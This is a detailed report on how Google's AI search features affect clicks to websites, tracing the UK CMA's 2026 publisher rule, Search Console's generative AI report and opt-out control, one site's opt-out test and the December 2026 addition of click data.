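On 17 July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that AI features alone were now sending billions of clicks to websites every week. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* noted that he gave no baseline, denominator or method. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether, or how much, the number has grown. The denominator would be the number of searches or AI answers it took to produce those clicks.

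These figures are too vague to show what share of Google's clicks comes from AI features. If "billions" means anything from two to ten billion, the share could be anywhere from about 3% (two billion AI clicks a week and ten billion Search clicks a day) to about 70% (ten billion a week and two billion a day). Fox's figure also looks smaller next to the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, since two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user.

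Clicks from AI features aren't necessarily additional. In the experiment, people clicked links in AI Overviews but clicked less overall. Fox's claim of billions could be true even if AI features displace more visits than they bring.

### Where both sides could be right

Google was mostly talking about total clicks, while the outside studies mostly measured clicks per search or visits to particular sites. Both can be right if people search more, as PPC Land points out. With 0.52 clicks per search instead of 0.64, as in the experiment, people would have to make about 23% more searches to produce the same number of clicks.

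Participants who saw AI Overviews didn't search noticeably more than those who didn't. They also made fewer clicks on searches that triggered AI Overviews, about 16 per person over the two weeks compared with about 23.5. But people who have spent a year learning that Google can answer long questions won't forget that in two weeks because an extension hides the answers. If AI features have changed what people use Google for, as Reid maintains, the experiment would largely have missed it. Searches could also increase for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case total clicks could be stable even though they would have grown without AI Overviews.

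Reid wrote that, within the stable total, traffic was moving from some sites to others, and that forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts were gaining. Publishers, especially small ones, may have been among those losing traffic. Search Engine Journal reported figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, showing that visits from search fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. These are simple comparisons over time, so they don't show how much of the fall AI features caused. They also don't contradict Reid's claim about the web as a whole.

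Google's claim about quality is harder to reconcile with the evidence. If AI Overviews mainly removed visits where people leave at once, the remaining visits should have been better. For example, if 25 of the 62 clicks per 100 searches without AI Overviews were bounces, and AI Overviews removed exactly those, the share of bounces would drop from 40% to zero. According to PPC Land, the revised paper compared the groups on three measures: how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None differed meaningfully. Google's definition of a quality click may use a different cut-off, and its data cover far more people. But on American desktop computers in early 2026, the visits that AI Overviews displaced seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained.

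## June 2026: the UK requires Google to report AI clicks

While outside researchers were estimating how AI Overviews affected traffic, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), could ask Google for its own figures. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) describes a randomised experiment inside Google, similar in concept to Agarwal and Sen's. On searches that would normally trigger an AI Overview, people clicked through to publishers' sites less often when Google showed one. The CMA left the size of this drop out of the public version, along with the drop across all searches, which was presumably smaller because AI Overviews appear on only a minority of them.

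Google therefore had its own estimate of displaced clicks, while site owners couldn't see the clicks they got from AI features. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to give site owners figures on those clicks.

### The legal route

The order is based on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the CMA write rules for a single company. The CMA must first investigate the company and give it "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, which means that the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. Only companies with a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can receive the status. It isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and it doesn't impose any rules by itself.

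The CMA chose Google's search business for its first investigation under the Act, in January 2025, and gave Google the status on 10 October. According to *Google's general search services* (CMA, 2026), Google's share among traditional search engines in the UK had been above 90% for at least 15 years. The CMA saw some AI assistants as an emerging threat to this position but was unsure whether the threat would last. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode because they are part of Search. It excludes Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant.

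The Act calls a rule for such a company a conduct requirement. Each requirement must serve at least one of three aims: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Before imposing one, the CMA must consult the public, consider how consumers would benefit, and show that the rule is proportionate. This means, among other things, that the rule would work and is no more burdensome than necessary. The CMA applied this test to the data duty and turned down several requests for more detailed figures, saying nobody had shown they were necessary.

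On 28 January 2026 the CMA consulted on four conduct requirements for Google, covering publishers, choice of search engine, the ranking of results and users' ability to take their search data elsewhere. On 3 June it imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement, its first conduct requirement for any company. The requirements on ranking and search data followed on 17 June, according to *The tiger awakes*, an account of the process by the law firm Steptoe.

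The publisher rule came so early mainly because the CMA investigated search first and, in June 2025, picked these four measures as likely to bring some of the quickest benefits. Google's attitude may also have helped. In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google denied that its recent changes to Search had harmed publishers and objected to parts of the draft, but it recognised that a new way to opt out could be useful to publishers.

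Until then, publishers had little choice about appearing in AI answers. The News Media Association, which represents about 900 British news titles, pointed out that publishers must let Google collect their pages to be found in Search, and that Google then uses the same pages for its AI features. In CMA data from news and press publishers, Google Search and Discover accounted for 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources together. A site could keep its text out of AI Overviews, but only by also giving up the preview text under its ordinary results. Google's research, from before the AI features, had found that showing less detail in this way cut traffic by 45%.

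Under the Publisher Conduct Requirement, Google must let publishers opt out without this penalty, credit its sources clearly, and give publishers data on how people use their content in AI features.

### What Google has to report

Paragraph 7 of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, a single sentence, requires Google to give publishers "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with their content where its AI search features use it. A publisher here is anyone who makes content available on the web, including newspapers, hobby bloggers and companies such as Trainline, a ticket seller that took part in the consultation.

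The CMA mentions clicks in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which explain how it reads the rule, but not in paragraph 7 itself. The notes are guidance rather than law, so Google may take a different approach if it can show the CMA that it still complies with paragraph 7.

According to the notes, the figures should allow publishers to make an informed decision about whether to opt out. In the January draft, the figures were also meant to help publishers make decisions about how Google uses their content in AI features and how easily people find it there, but the CMA dropped this purpose from the final notes. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA still expects the figures to help publishers see what brings people to their sites, but Google no longer has to design them for that.

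The notes list three kinds of figures. The first is impressions, which the CMA describes as data on the display of a publisher's content in an AI feature. These should include data on "where" Google attributes the content to the publisher. It is unclear from the notes whether "where" means the position of the link within the answer or just which answers credit the publisher.

It's also unclear whether an answer that draws on a site's work without linking to it should count as an impression. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, had asked for data on "zero-impression grounding". Grounding means using web pages to write and check an AI answer, so DMG Media presumably meant cases where Google uses a page without showing a link to it. The CMA didn't add this data to its list.

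The second is clicks from links in AI features to the publisher's website. Google should also give publishers an easy way to identify these visits when they arrive, so that publishers can judge their value.

The third is CTR, which the notes define as the percentage of users who click, whereas Search Console divides clicks by impressions. The two can differ a lot when one person sees a site under several AI Mode answers and clicks only once. The CMA's consultation document also divides clicks by impressions, so the wording in the notes is probably imprecise.

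Google should provide all this for each publisher through a commonly accessible platform, such as Search Console. The figures must also be fully separate from those for ordinary results, including images and videos, instead of being included in a combined total.

The duty doesn't cover Gemini, even though publishers can use the new controls to keep their content out of it. The CMA expected competition from other AI assistants to push Google to give publishers suitable information for Gemini, but it saw no such pressure in Search.

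The notes don't mention figures for individual pages or search terms either. Some publishers' groups wanted to know which types of query are most likely to trigger an AI feature. Others asked how often Google collects their pages and for what purpose. The European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group wanted figures for comparing how AI features and ordinary search affect traffic. That request came closest to asking for displaced clicks. The CMA kept its original list, which it considered enough for publishers to use the opt-out effectively.

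The list gives a publisher about half of what it needs for that decision. Suppose a recipe site gets 5,000 clicks a month from ordinary results and 500 from AI features. If it opts out, it will lose those 500 clicks, minus any from visitors who find it further down the page. The click figures give a rough upper limit on the direct loss, but they don't show how many visits the site would gain. Google can still put an AI Overview based on other recipe sites at the top of the page, and many people will still have no reason to scroll down. The missing percentage from Google's experiment wouldn't show the gain either, because the experiment compared pages with and without an AI Overview, not AI Overviews with and without a particular site.

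The owner could find out more by opting one section of the site out of AI features and comparing it with the rest. Knowing the number of AI clicks helps here too, since a section that gets only ten a month would lose little traffic in the test.

Publishers may also use the figures when they negotiate with Google over payment for their content. The CMA expects that being able to opt out will strengthen their position, and a publisher that knows how much traffic it gets in return can make a better case.

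### The dispute over separate figures

The most common data request in the consultation was for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The BBC, the Financial Times, the News Media Association and Trainline were among those who asked for them. Guardian Media Group argued that control over content is only meaningful if publishers have granular data to guide their decisions. Supporters of separate figures said that people use the two features differently and that the features send different amounts of traffic to websites. A publisher with this data could adapt its articles or commercial strategy to each feature.

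Google argued against this before the January consultation. It said that individual features would change over time, so a rule based on them would soon be out of date, and that it had never provided such figures for the features of its ordinary results. The second reason describes Google's past practice but doesn't justify it.

Google later gave the CMA more substantial arguments. It said that AI Overviews and AI Mode were becoming a single experience, because users can move between them without repeating the original question, and that splitting the clicks would misrepresent what those users did. It also said that separate figures would be highly volatile, which would make them hard to compare over time and could hide longer-term trends.

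The CMA redacted the cause of this volatility from the public version of its decision, so outsiders can't properly assess the argument. The cause may be that Google often changes which searches lead to which feature. Moving a group of searches from AI Overviews to AI Mode would lower a site's figures for the first and raise them for the second, even if the site's total visits stayed the same, so a single total would be steadier.

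But a total can mislead as well. In this invented example, people click at exactly the same rate in both months:

| | Month one: impressions | Month one: clicks | Month one: CTR | Month two: impressions | Month two: clicks | Month two: CTR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Overviews | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| AI Mode | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| Both together | 11,000 | 150 | 1.4% | 15,000 | 350 | 2.3% |

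The site appeared in AI Mode more often, but an owner who sees only the bottom row might conclude that its links had become more appealing. With separate figures, the owner could see what had changed and could still add the two rows to get a more stable total. Volatility is therefore a good reason to show a total, but a weaker reason to leave out the separate figures.

Google can also separate the clicks when users move between features. It has had different rules for numbering links in AI Overviews and AI Mode, so its systems must record which of the two a link appeared in.

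A better argument for the CMA's position is that publishers can't opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. Several had asked for separate controls too. Some worried that they would have to accept AI Mode because they couldn't risk disappearing from AI Overviews, which are so prominent on the results page. The CMA had seen no evidence that separate controls were necessary and thought they might make the choice too complicated. If publishers have to accept or refuse both features together, the combined figures are the ones that matter for that decision. Separate figures would mainly have helped publishers adapt their content, the purpose the CMA dropped from its notes.

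In January the CMA had found it unclear whether publishers could do anything useful with separate figures, and it invited more evidence. In June it left the standard unchanged without discussing the publishers' reasons individually. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement*, a one-page summary from August, describes the required figures as "aggregated across features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode". The rule does not prevent Google from separating them.

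### Who decides what a click is worth

The second dispute was about the quality of clicks. Google had been saying since 2025 that AI features sent websites better visitors, and publishers told the CMA that they had no accurate way to check. Click quality could easily affect a publisher's decision to opt out, since a newspaper may prefer 100 visits that lead to five subscriptions over 1,000 that lead to none.

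In January the CMA suggested that Google could either calculate a measure of click quality and give it to publishers, or mark the visits that came from AI features so that publishers could work out the value of those visits themselves. Most of those who supported action on click quality preferred the second option. A few organisations wanted Google to provide more data, such as how deeply visitors engaged with a site, how many bought something, and whether each visitor was a person or a machine.

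Google replied that most publishers already had the tools they needed in Search Console and web analytics software. It added that requiring it to produce new quality measures would be unfair, because it would have to reveal its methods while its competitors would not.

The first part of this reply was weak at the time. Search Console gave publishers only the combined total, and it doesn't track visitors after they reach a site. A publisher's own software does, but it can't compare visitors from AI features with other visitors from Google unless it can tell the two groups apart. The CMA concluded that the existing information wasn't enough.

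The CMA took the second part more seriously. It chose a referral label, this report's term for information sent with a visit that shows whether the visit came from an AI feature or from the rest of Search. The CMA considered this less burdensome than a new measure, and Google wouldn't have to reveal how it judges quality internally. The CMA also thought publishers would trust their own assessments more than a score from Google. This seems right, since Google has an interest in a high score and defines "quality click" vaguely.

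With labels, a newspaper might find that 2,000 visits from AI features led to 20 subscriptions, a rate of 1%, while 20,000 visits from ordinary results led to 100, a rate of 0.5%. Each visitor from AI features would be worth about twice as much, but these visitors would bring in far fewer subscriptions overall. A site funded by advertising could count the pages people open instead, so a single score from Google would be unlikely to suit both.

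Small sites would learn less. If a blog gets 40 visits a month from AI features and about 1% of visitors subscribe, it can expect one subscription every two or three months. It could take years to tell whether these visits are better than average. The labels also cover only people who arrive, so if AI features bring a site better visitors but keep many more away, the labels will show only the improvement.

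The CMA asks for "a means by which publishers can easily identify those clicks" but doesn't prescribe a technical form for the label. This wording, too, is in the notes rather than in paragraph 7. The label doesn't have to distinguish AI Overviews from AI Mode, so publishers can't use it to get around the decision on separate figures.

### Deadlines, territory and enforcement

The rule gives Google until 3 December 2026 to provide the data, six months after the CMA published it. The Financial Times and two news trade bodies had argued that this was longer than necessary. Only the control for opting out individual pages has a later deadline, 3 March 2027, because Google told the CMA that the engineering would take longer. The rule remains in force until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it first.

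The duty applies only to AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. A British newspaper, for example, isn't entitled to figures on its readers in New York. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location that a person's device reports.

The January draft was less clear about this. It defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available to people in the UK, which describes almost every website. Google objected that the rule might then cover a foreign publisher's content even when Google showed it to people abroad, and the CMA changed the wording. Google is free to provide the same figures everywhere, but if it doesn't, the limit could matter to large British publishers. The CMA notes that the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas and that the Independent gets about a quarter from the United States.

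Google must report on its own compliance. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires it to appoint an officer who monitors compliance and declares that they have taken reasonable steps to ensure each report is complete and accurate. The reports must state which figures publishers receive, how far Google aggregates them and where publishers can find them. Google must also explain how the figures help publishers make informed decisions and how far it has followed the CMA's notes. For instance, it would have to explain a decision not to provide referral labels.

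Google's first report is due on 3 January 2027. It covers 3 June to 3 December 2026, so it will mostly describe preparations and how things stood on the day the rule took effect. The second is due on 3 July 2027, and after that Google reports once a year. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential information.

Several publishers and trade bodies wanted an independent audit at the start. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA decided it didn't need one. The regulator can still order an outside review if it has concerns. For a serious failure to comply, the CMA can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to make specific changes, according to the law firm Muckle LLP.

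The CMA will also look at impressions, clicks and referrals to see whether the rule helps publishers keep their traffic. It has told Parliament that it is ready to propose further measures if publishers still don't get a fair exchange from Google. These could include work on payment for content.

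## June to November 2026: a report without clicks and a way to opt out

On 3 June 2026, the day the UK's CMA imposed its rule, Google announced two additions to Search Console. The generative AI report showed site owners how often AI features linked to their sites, and the opt-out control let them keep their sites out of those features. The rule gave Google until 3 December to provide both. Because the report didn't include clicks, owners considering opting out couldn't see how many visits they would lose.

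### What the report showed

The report has separate versions for Search and Discover. Both count impressions by page, country and date, and the Search version also counts them by device. The owner of a gardening site could see, for example, that a page about weeds had appeared in AI answers 5,000 times in a month, mostly on phones in the UK. The owner couldn't see how often people had clicked on it or what they had searched for.

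The report didn't show users' searches, which made it hard to tell why a page had appeared. Google's AI features may find a page through a related search that nobody typed, so the owner of the gardening site couldn't reliably guess the user's question from the page's subject.

A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable (2026) that the company would "introduce additional metrics over time". In July, Search Engine Journal noted that Google still hadn't specified which ones or when.

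The Search version combines AI Overviews and AI Mode. Practical Ecommerce's *Search Console’s New AI Data Is a Start* notes that it has no filter to show which of the two produced an impression. According to TechWyse's *Google’s John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted*, Mueller said that an impression requires a link to a page, and that a brand's presence in the answer isn't enough. If an AI answer recommends a company's lawnmower by name but links only to a magazine's review of it, the magazine gets the impression. Mueller wasn't sure whether a site's small icon counts when it appears alone, because he didn't know if Google makes it a link.

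The page figures don't always add up to the site's total. If one AI answer links to a site's guide to weeds and to its page on lawn seed, each page gets an impression in the table, but the chart above it shows only one impression for the whole site. The table also has the usual Search Console limit of 1,000 rows, which is enough for a blog but covers only a small part of a newspaper's archive.

The first owners to get the report found that its data began on 18 May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable, so it couldn't show how a site's AI impressions had grown since AI Overviews launched two years earlier. But the data began three weeks after Google fixed the fault that had inflated impressions for almost a year. Google lists a logging error that made impressions in the Discover version of the report too low for 24 June.

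### From a few British sites to all sites

At first only a small group of UK site owners had the report and the control, which seemed to appear only for .co.uk addresses. Later in June, Search Engine Roundtable reported that people in India were seeing the report for Indian sites. Mueller said Google was adding sites gradually and reviewing feedback. He also asked for patience, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search Console AI performance reports rolling out to more users*. The opt-out control began to appear on accounts outside the UK in July.

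On 11 August Schwartz found the report on all of the about 25 sites he checked from those he had access to, and wrote that everyone now seemed to have it. He corrected this the same day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) includes Mueller's reply that it was "not yet every domain".

Google had given all websites worldwide access to the report by 31 August, according to a note it added to its June announcement. *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) quotes the note. Google added a matching note to the help page for the opt-out control. *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the release on 31 August.

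The release is easy to misdate to September because *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) covered it again on 1 September with the words "For real this time", and Google's help pages for the report still described the rollout as unfinished. Some site owners may well have first seen the report in September, and others may not have seen it at all, because Google leaves it out when a site has too few AI impressions.

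### The argument over impressions without clicks

Many SEO consultants welcomed the report but complained that it lacked click data. Gabe responded, "AI reporting coming to GSC! Awesome! No click data. NOT Awesome." Aleyda Solís called it a start. Joy Hawkins, who owns the agency Sterling Sky, said she could "only imagine" why Google would leave out clicks. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*, which collected these reactions, added that publishers still couldn't test Reid's claim that AI Overviews mostly remove visits of little value.

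At the end of July, search consultant Dan Taylor went further in *Google’s ‘Generative AI’ Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers*, published in Search Engine Journal. He argued that an impression without a click has no economic value for a business, and that a marketing team celebrating rising AI impressions may overlook a collapse in visits and sales.

The warning is sensible, particularly for a team that has to show some growth to its employer. If AI impressions triple while visits fall by a quarter, a slide showing only the impressions looks like good news. But the main Performance report still showed total clicks, so anyone who looked at both reports would have noticed the fall, though not how much AI features had caused or softened it.

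Taylor also criticised average position. In his example, a page has a link in an AI Overview at position 1 and an ordinary result at position 4, and Search Console reports 2.5. Google's published rule counts only the highest position, so the figure should be 1, which makes the page's ranking look even better. This problem affects the main Performance report, not the generative AI report, which launched without positions.

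On a more favourable view, impressions at least show owners which of their pages AI features link to. Shelby (2026), in *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here's How To Read Them*, accepts that impressions can't show why Google used a page or whether its appearance mattered to anyone. According to the article's summary, the report is most useful for comparing which pages Google uses in AI answers with how those pages rank in ordinary results. A page that ranks poorly but often appears in AI answers may contain something useful for those answers, such as a clear table of weedkillers and the plants they harm. A page that ranks first but never appears in AI answers might lack such content, or people may reach it through searches that don't bring up an AI answer.

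Impressions also put an upper limit on AI clicks, because people can't click on a link that they haven't been shown. Here is an invented gardening site with three pages:

| Page | AI impressions | Total clicks | Possible AI clicks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guide to weeds | 5,000 | 40 | 0 to 40 |
| Lawnmower reviews | 10 | 60 | 0 to 10 |
| Opening hours | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| All pages | 5,010 | 190 | 0 to 50 |

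Before June 2026, the owner knew only that AI features had brought between 0 and 190 visits. With the new report, the owner could lower the maximum to 50. That might be enough to reassure the owner of a site that appears in few AI answers. It would help much less with a site whose most visited pages all have thousands of AI impressions, and the owners of those sites presumably most wanted to know how many visits AI features brought.

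Subtracting AI impressions from total impressions can undercount a page's ordinary impressions, because a page that appears both in an AI feature and as an ordinary result in the same search gets only one impression in the total. If a page has 8,000 impressions in total and 5,000 in AI features, the remaining 3,000 come from searches where it appeared only as an ordinary result. It may also have appeared as an ordinary result in many of the other 5,000 searches.

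In February 2026, before Google released its report, Microsoft added an AI Performance dashboard to Bing Webmaster Tools, its equivalent of Search Console. The dashboard shows how often AI answers cite a site, but it launched without click data, according to Rank My Business (2026), an Australian marketing agency. Site owners therefore couldn't cite Bing as proof that a search company was willing to share this data. The omission doesn't show that the data was hard to provide, either, since Microsoft may have had the same commercial reasons as Google to keep it private.

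### What the opt-out control does

The control is a setting in Search Console with two main choices. By default, a site's content can appear in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. If the owner excludes the site, Google stops linking to it in these features and stops using its pages to write or check the answers. The site then gets no impressions or clicks from them. Google describes this in its help page *Search generative AI control*.

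AI answers still appear after a site opts out. Google warns on the same page that content from other sites will still be available in AI features and "may appear similar to yours".

After a site opts out, Google can still use its pages to improve Search in general, for instance to understand the language of people's searches. Shops that list their products on Google through Merchant Center stay in it. To limit the use of their pages for training AI models, site owners need a separate setting, Google-Extended, which they put in a file on their own site. It also controls whether the Gemini assistant can use their pages to support its answers. 9to5Google, a technology news site, confirms that the Search Console control doesn't cover the Gemini app.

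The control applies to a property, Search Console's term for a site or part of a site that an owner has registered. A property can be a whole domain such as example.com, a subdomain such as blog.example.com, or every page whose address starts with a given prefix, such as https://example.com/recipes/. A smaller property follows the setting of the nearest larger one that contains it, unless its owner chooses differently. A newspaper could therefore exclude its whole domain except the recipes, or exclude only the recipes.

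Someone who registers only https://www.example.com/ and excludes it will leave blog.example.com in the AI features, because the blog's address doesn't begin that way. The http version of the site is also separate. Excluding the whole domain covers both.

A newspaper that keeps all its articles in one folder can't use the control to withhold its investigations while still offering its weather reports. To do that, it needs the control for individual pages, which the CMA requires by March 2027.

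Google let the first owners choose a setting in advance and began applying their choices on 17 June. It tells owners that a change should take a few days, or longer if its systems have stored older copies of a page.

### Google's assurance about ordinary results

Google says it won't use the control as a ranking signal outside the AI features, so opting out shouldn't lower a page's position in the ordinary results. The UK rule also forbids Google from penalising sites that opt out. But rankings change all the time for other reasons, so a single owner whose page dropped after opting out would have trouble proving the cause.

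The assurance also applies only to ranking. If its owner opts out, a page can keep first place and still lose visits because the AI Overview above it no longer links to it. Google suggested on its help page that owners use the generative AI report to get an idea of how opting out might affect their traffic. Until December, the report could give them only a rough idea because it didn't include clicks. An owner with 5,000 AI impressions a month would lose five clicks at a CTR of 0.1% and 100 at a CTR of 2%.

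In a poll that Schwartz ran before the launch, 33% of respondents said they would block Google from using their content in AI features. He doubted that many would do it. Rahul Jain, the head of Noble, argued that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped, because it would remove them from where people are looking. Noble sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, so it would lose potential customers if opting out became popular.

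The researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argued in the *Journal of European Competition Law and Practice* that forcing Google to offer an opt-out from AI Overviews would neither protect publishers' business models nor give them a meaningful choice. Their paper discloses that Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022.

The weedy lawn example shows why they may be right. Suppose ten sites have good advice on the subject and an AI Overview needs only three. Google can easily replace one site that opts out, but if all ten opted out together, it might have to show an ordinary results page or a much worse summary. Each site would then gain by being the only one to opt back in. The problem is probably smaller for a newspaper with an exclusive story, at least until other papers have rewritten it.

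### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

News publishers may have another reason to hesitate. In the summer of 2026, NewzDash, which tracks publishers' visibility in Google, found that some AI Overviews included Top Stories, the row of current news articles that Google shows among its ordinary results.

According to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* (2026), this happened in 15.5% of the US results for trending news that had Top Stories, and in 17.46% of the UK ones. When the row was inside an AI Overview, NewzDash didn't find a second one elsewhere on the page. Its founder, John Shehata, thinks publishers that opt out will probably disappear from the rows inside AI Overviews. If so, they couldn't make up for the loss by appearing in the usual row on the same page.

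Google hasn't confirmed this, and its help page can support either reading. According to the page, an excluded site won't appear in AI features, which suggests that Shehata is right, but the control doesn't affect whether the site appears in other parts of Search. Publishers would need to know whether Top Stories still counts as another part of Search when Google puts it inside an AI Overview.

Even if Shehata is right, an American publisher could still appear in the other 84.5% of these results. The loss could still be serious for a newspaper that gets much of its traffic from breaking news. NewzDash published the percentages without its sample size or collection dates, and it sells tracking services to the publishers who might worry about them. Kyle Sutton, who leads search at *The Washington Post*, said that people seemed to be seeing the pattern much more often, but he called this anecdotal.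 NewzDash planned to test directly what opting out does. A publisher could also opt out one section of its site and check whether those articles still appear in the rows inside AI Overviews.

### One site opts out for 28 days

Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search, used the opt-out control to estimate how many clicks came from Google's AI features, a number that Search Console did not report. On 5 November, he described the test in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026). Search Engine Journal covered it four days later in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026).

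After Google opened the control to everyone in August, Shepard excluded his site from the AI features for 28 days and then let it back in. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of all its impressions in Search. The AI impressions fell to zero within an hour of the change, much faster than Google had led owners to expect, and came back almost as quickly when he ended the exclusion. In one search Shepard shows, the site had three links in the AI answer and first place in the ordinary results. After he opted out, the three links were gone and the site was still first.

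Shepard then compared total clicks, which Search Console did show, between the periods when the site was in the AI features and the period when it was out. From the difference, he estimated that people clicked on about 0.9% of the site's AI impressions, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%. The site's overall CTR was about 0.4%.

With these rounded figures, a tenth of the impressions can bring about a fifth of the clicks. Out of every 100,000 impressions, 10,000 come from AI features and, at a CTR of 0.9%, bring 90 clicks. All 100,000, at 0.4%, bring 400 clicks, so the AI share is 22.5%, close to the 21% that Shepard reports. His range for the CTR corresponds to a share of roughly 16% to 26%.

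Shepard also found that the site's ordinary results had a CTR about 2.3% higher while the site was in the AI features. The gain was largest for the pages that appeared most often in AI answers. He suggests that people who see a site's name twice on one page trust it more. Including this gain, he attributes 23% of the site's clicks from Search to AI features.

This second finding is much weaker than the first because the site is small. Its impressions and CTR imply about 20 to 40 clicks a day, or 560 to 1,120 in 28 days, with AI features accounting for roughly 120 to 250. Chance alone will often move a total this size by 25 or 30 clicks, so an effect of 21% stands out clearly. But a 2.3% gain in ordinary clicks is about 10 to 20 clicks, which could easily be luck. The pattern across pages makes Shepard's explanation somewhat more plausible, but each page has even fewer clicks.

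Something else could also have affected the site's clicks during those four weeks. If the season or a change in Google's rankings had reduced them by 10%, nearly half of the apparent loss would have been unrelated to AI features. Letting the site back in helps to guard against this, since a fall with another cause probably wouldn't end just when the site returned. Excluding only half of the site and comparing it with the other half would have been safer.

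While the site was opted out, some people who would have clicked on its links in AI answers may have clicked on its ordinary results instead. Those clicks stayed in the site's total, so Shepard's estimate doesn't include them. This makes the estimate more useful to an owner deciding whether to opt out, but it may be lower than a direct count of AI clicks.

Shepard warns that the results come from one site and shouldn't be generalized to others. He had also worked hard to get AI features to link to his site, which may have raised their share of its clicks. The site's low overall CTR matters just as much. If another site also got 10% of its impressions from AI features, at the same 0.9% CTR, but its ordinary results had a 3% CTR, AI features would bring only about 3% of its clicks.

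The test also does not contradict Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which removed AI Overviews altogether instead of removing one site from them. A publisher may lose many readers to AI Overviews and then lose some more by opting out of them.

Shepard had to estimate the clicks because Google still wasn't publishing them. On 2 November, three days before his post and a month before the UK deadline, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had nothing to announce about adding more AI data to Search Console.

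## 29 November to 1 December 2026: clicks are added to the report

On the afternoon of Sunday 29 November 2026, Schwartz reported that Google would add clicks to the generative AI report "in the coming weeks". Google had said at the start of the month that it had nothing to announce, and Schwartz had only one anonymous source.

In his article, Schwartz reported what the source had told him about clicks coming and roughly when. He guessed that Google would begin with a limited number of users, probably under non-disclosure agreements, and open the data to everyone later. He also suspected that the release would come sooner than his source expected, because Google generally stops changing its software before the end-of-year holidays. He illustrated the article with a screenshot he had edited to include clicks, and told readers that it wasn't real. This was a sensible precaution, because a fake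 screenshot of an AI filter had misled people in the industry a little over a year before.

Google announced the click data on the morning of Tuesday 1 December, less than two days after Schwartz's article. The source was right that clicks would be added, and Schwartz was right that they would come early but wrong about the slow start. Google began giving the figures to sites worldwide that same day. The June rollout had started with a small group of British sites and taken almost three months to reach everyone.

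Besides clicks and CTR, Google announced query groups, which sort users' searches into topics, and a metric called AI impression share, neither of which Schwartz had predicted. Google's post for site owners also covered groups of properties, and Schwartz mentions a new dashboard that shows how several websites, social accounts and video channels perform together.

Southern reported on 1 December that clicks and CTR were in Search Console, but query groups and AI impression share were still to come. A day later, Google's guide to AI search for website owners already explained how to use all four. Google may have updated the guide before releasing the last two, so this doesn't prove that owners could see them yet.

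### Clicks and click-through rate

A click in the generative AI report is a visit to the site from an AI feature, according to the revised help page that Schwartz quotes. Impressions and CTR keep their usual meanings.

Both the Search and Discover versions of the report have the new columns. On launch day, Wilson-Beales could compare the CTRs of several sites over two periods, so Google had included clicks from earlier dates. It had already been counting clicks on AI Overviews in the combined total since 2024.

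With the new column, owners can split that total. According to Google's help page, the AI clicks in the Search version belong to the "Web" search type in the Performance report. An owner can subtract a month's AI clicks from that month's Web clicks to get the clicks from ordinary results. If a site had 400 Web clicks and 100 came from AI features, the other 300 came from ordinary results.

The same subtraction doesn't work for impressions, because the combined total counts a page only once per search. It also doesn't work for dates before May 2026, when the report's data began, so a site owner who lost half their visits in 2025 still can't find out how many of the remaining visits came from AI features at the time.

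The CTR column needs some care, because two links in one AI answer give each page an impression but the whole site only one. If Google has kept this rule from June, it now affects CTR too. Suppose that 1,000 AI answers each link to two pages of a gardening site, its guide to weeds and its page on lawn seed:

| | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guide to weeds | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
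| Page on lawn seed | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Whole site, no filter | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Both pages, with a page filter | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |

The site's CTR is higher than that of either page. When the owner filters by page address, Google counts each page separately and the rate halves. A newspaper that compares the filtered rate for its sports section with the unfiltered rate for the whole site may wrongly conclude that sport is doing badly, when only the counting has changed. Comparing two filtered sections is safer.

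The newest figures can also change for a few hours while Google is still collecting data, and the chart marks them with a dotted line. Days begin and end at midnight Pacific Time. For a British site, a "Tuesday" in Search Console normally runs from 8 a.m. on Tuesday to 8 a.m. on Wednesday, which makes it harder to match the clicks to a day's visits in the site's own statistics.

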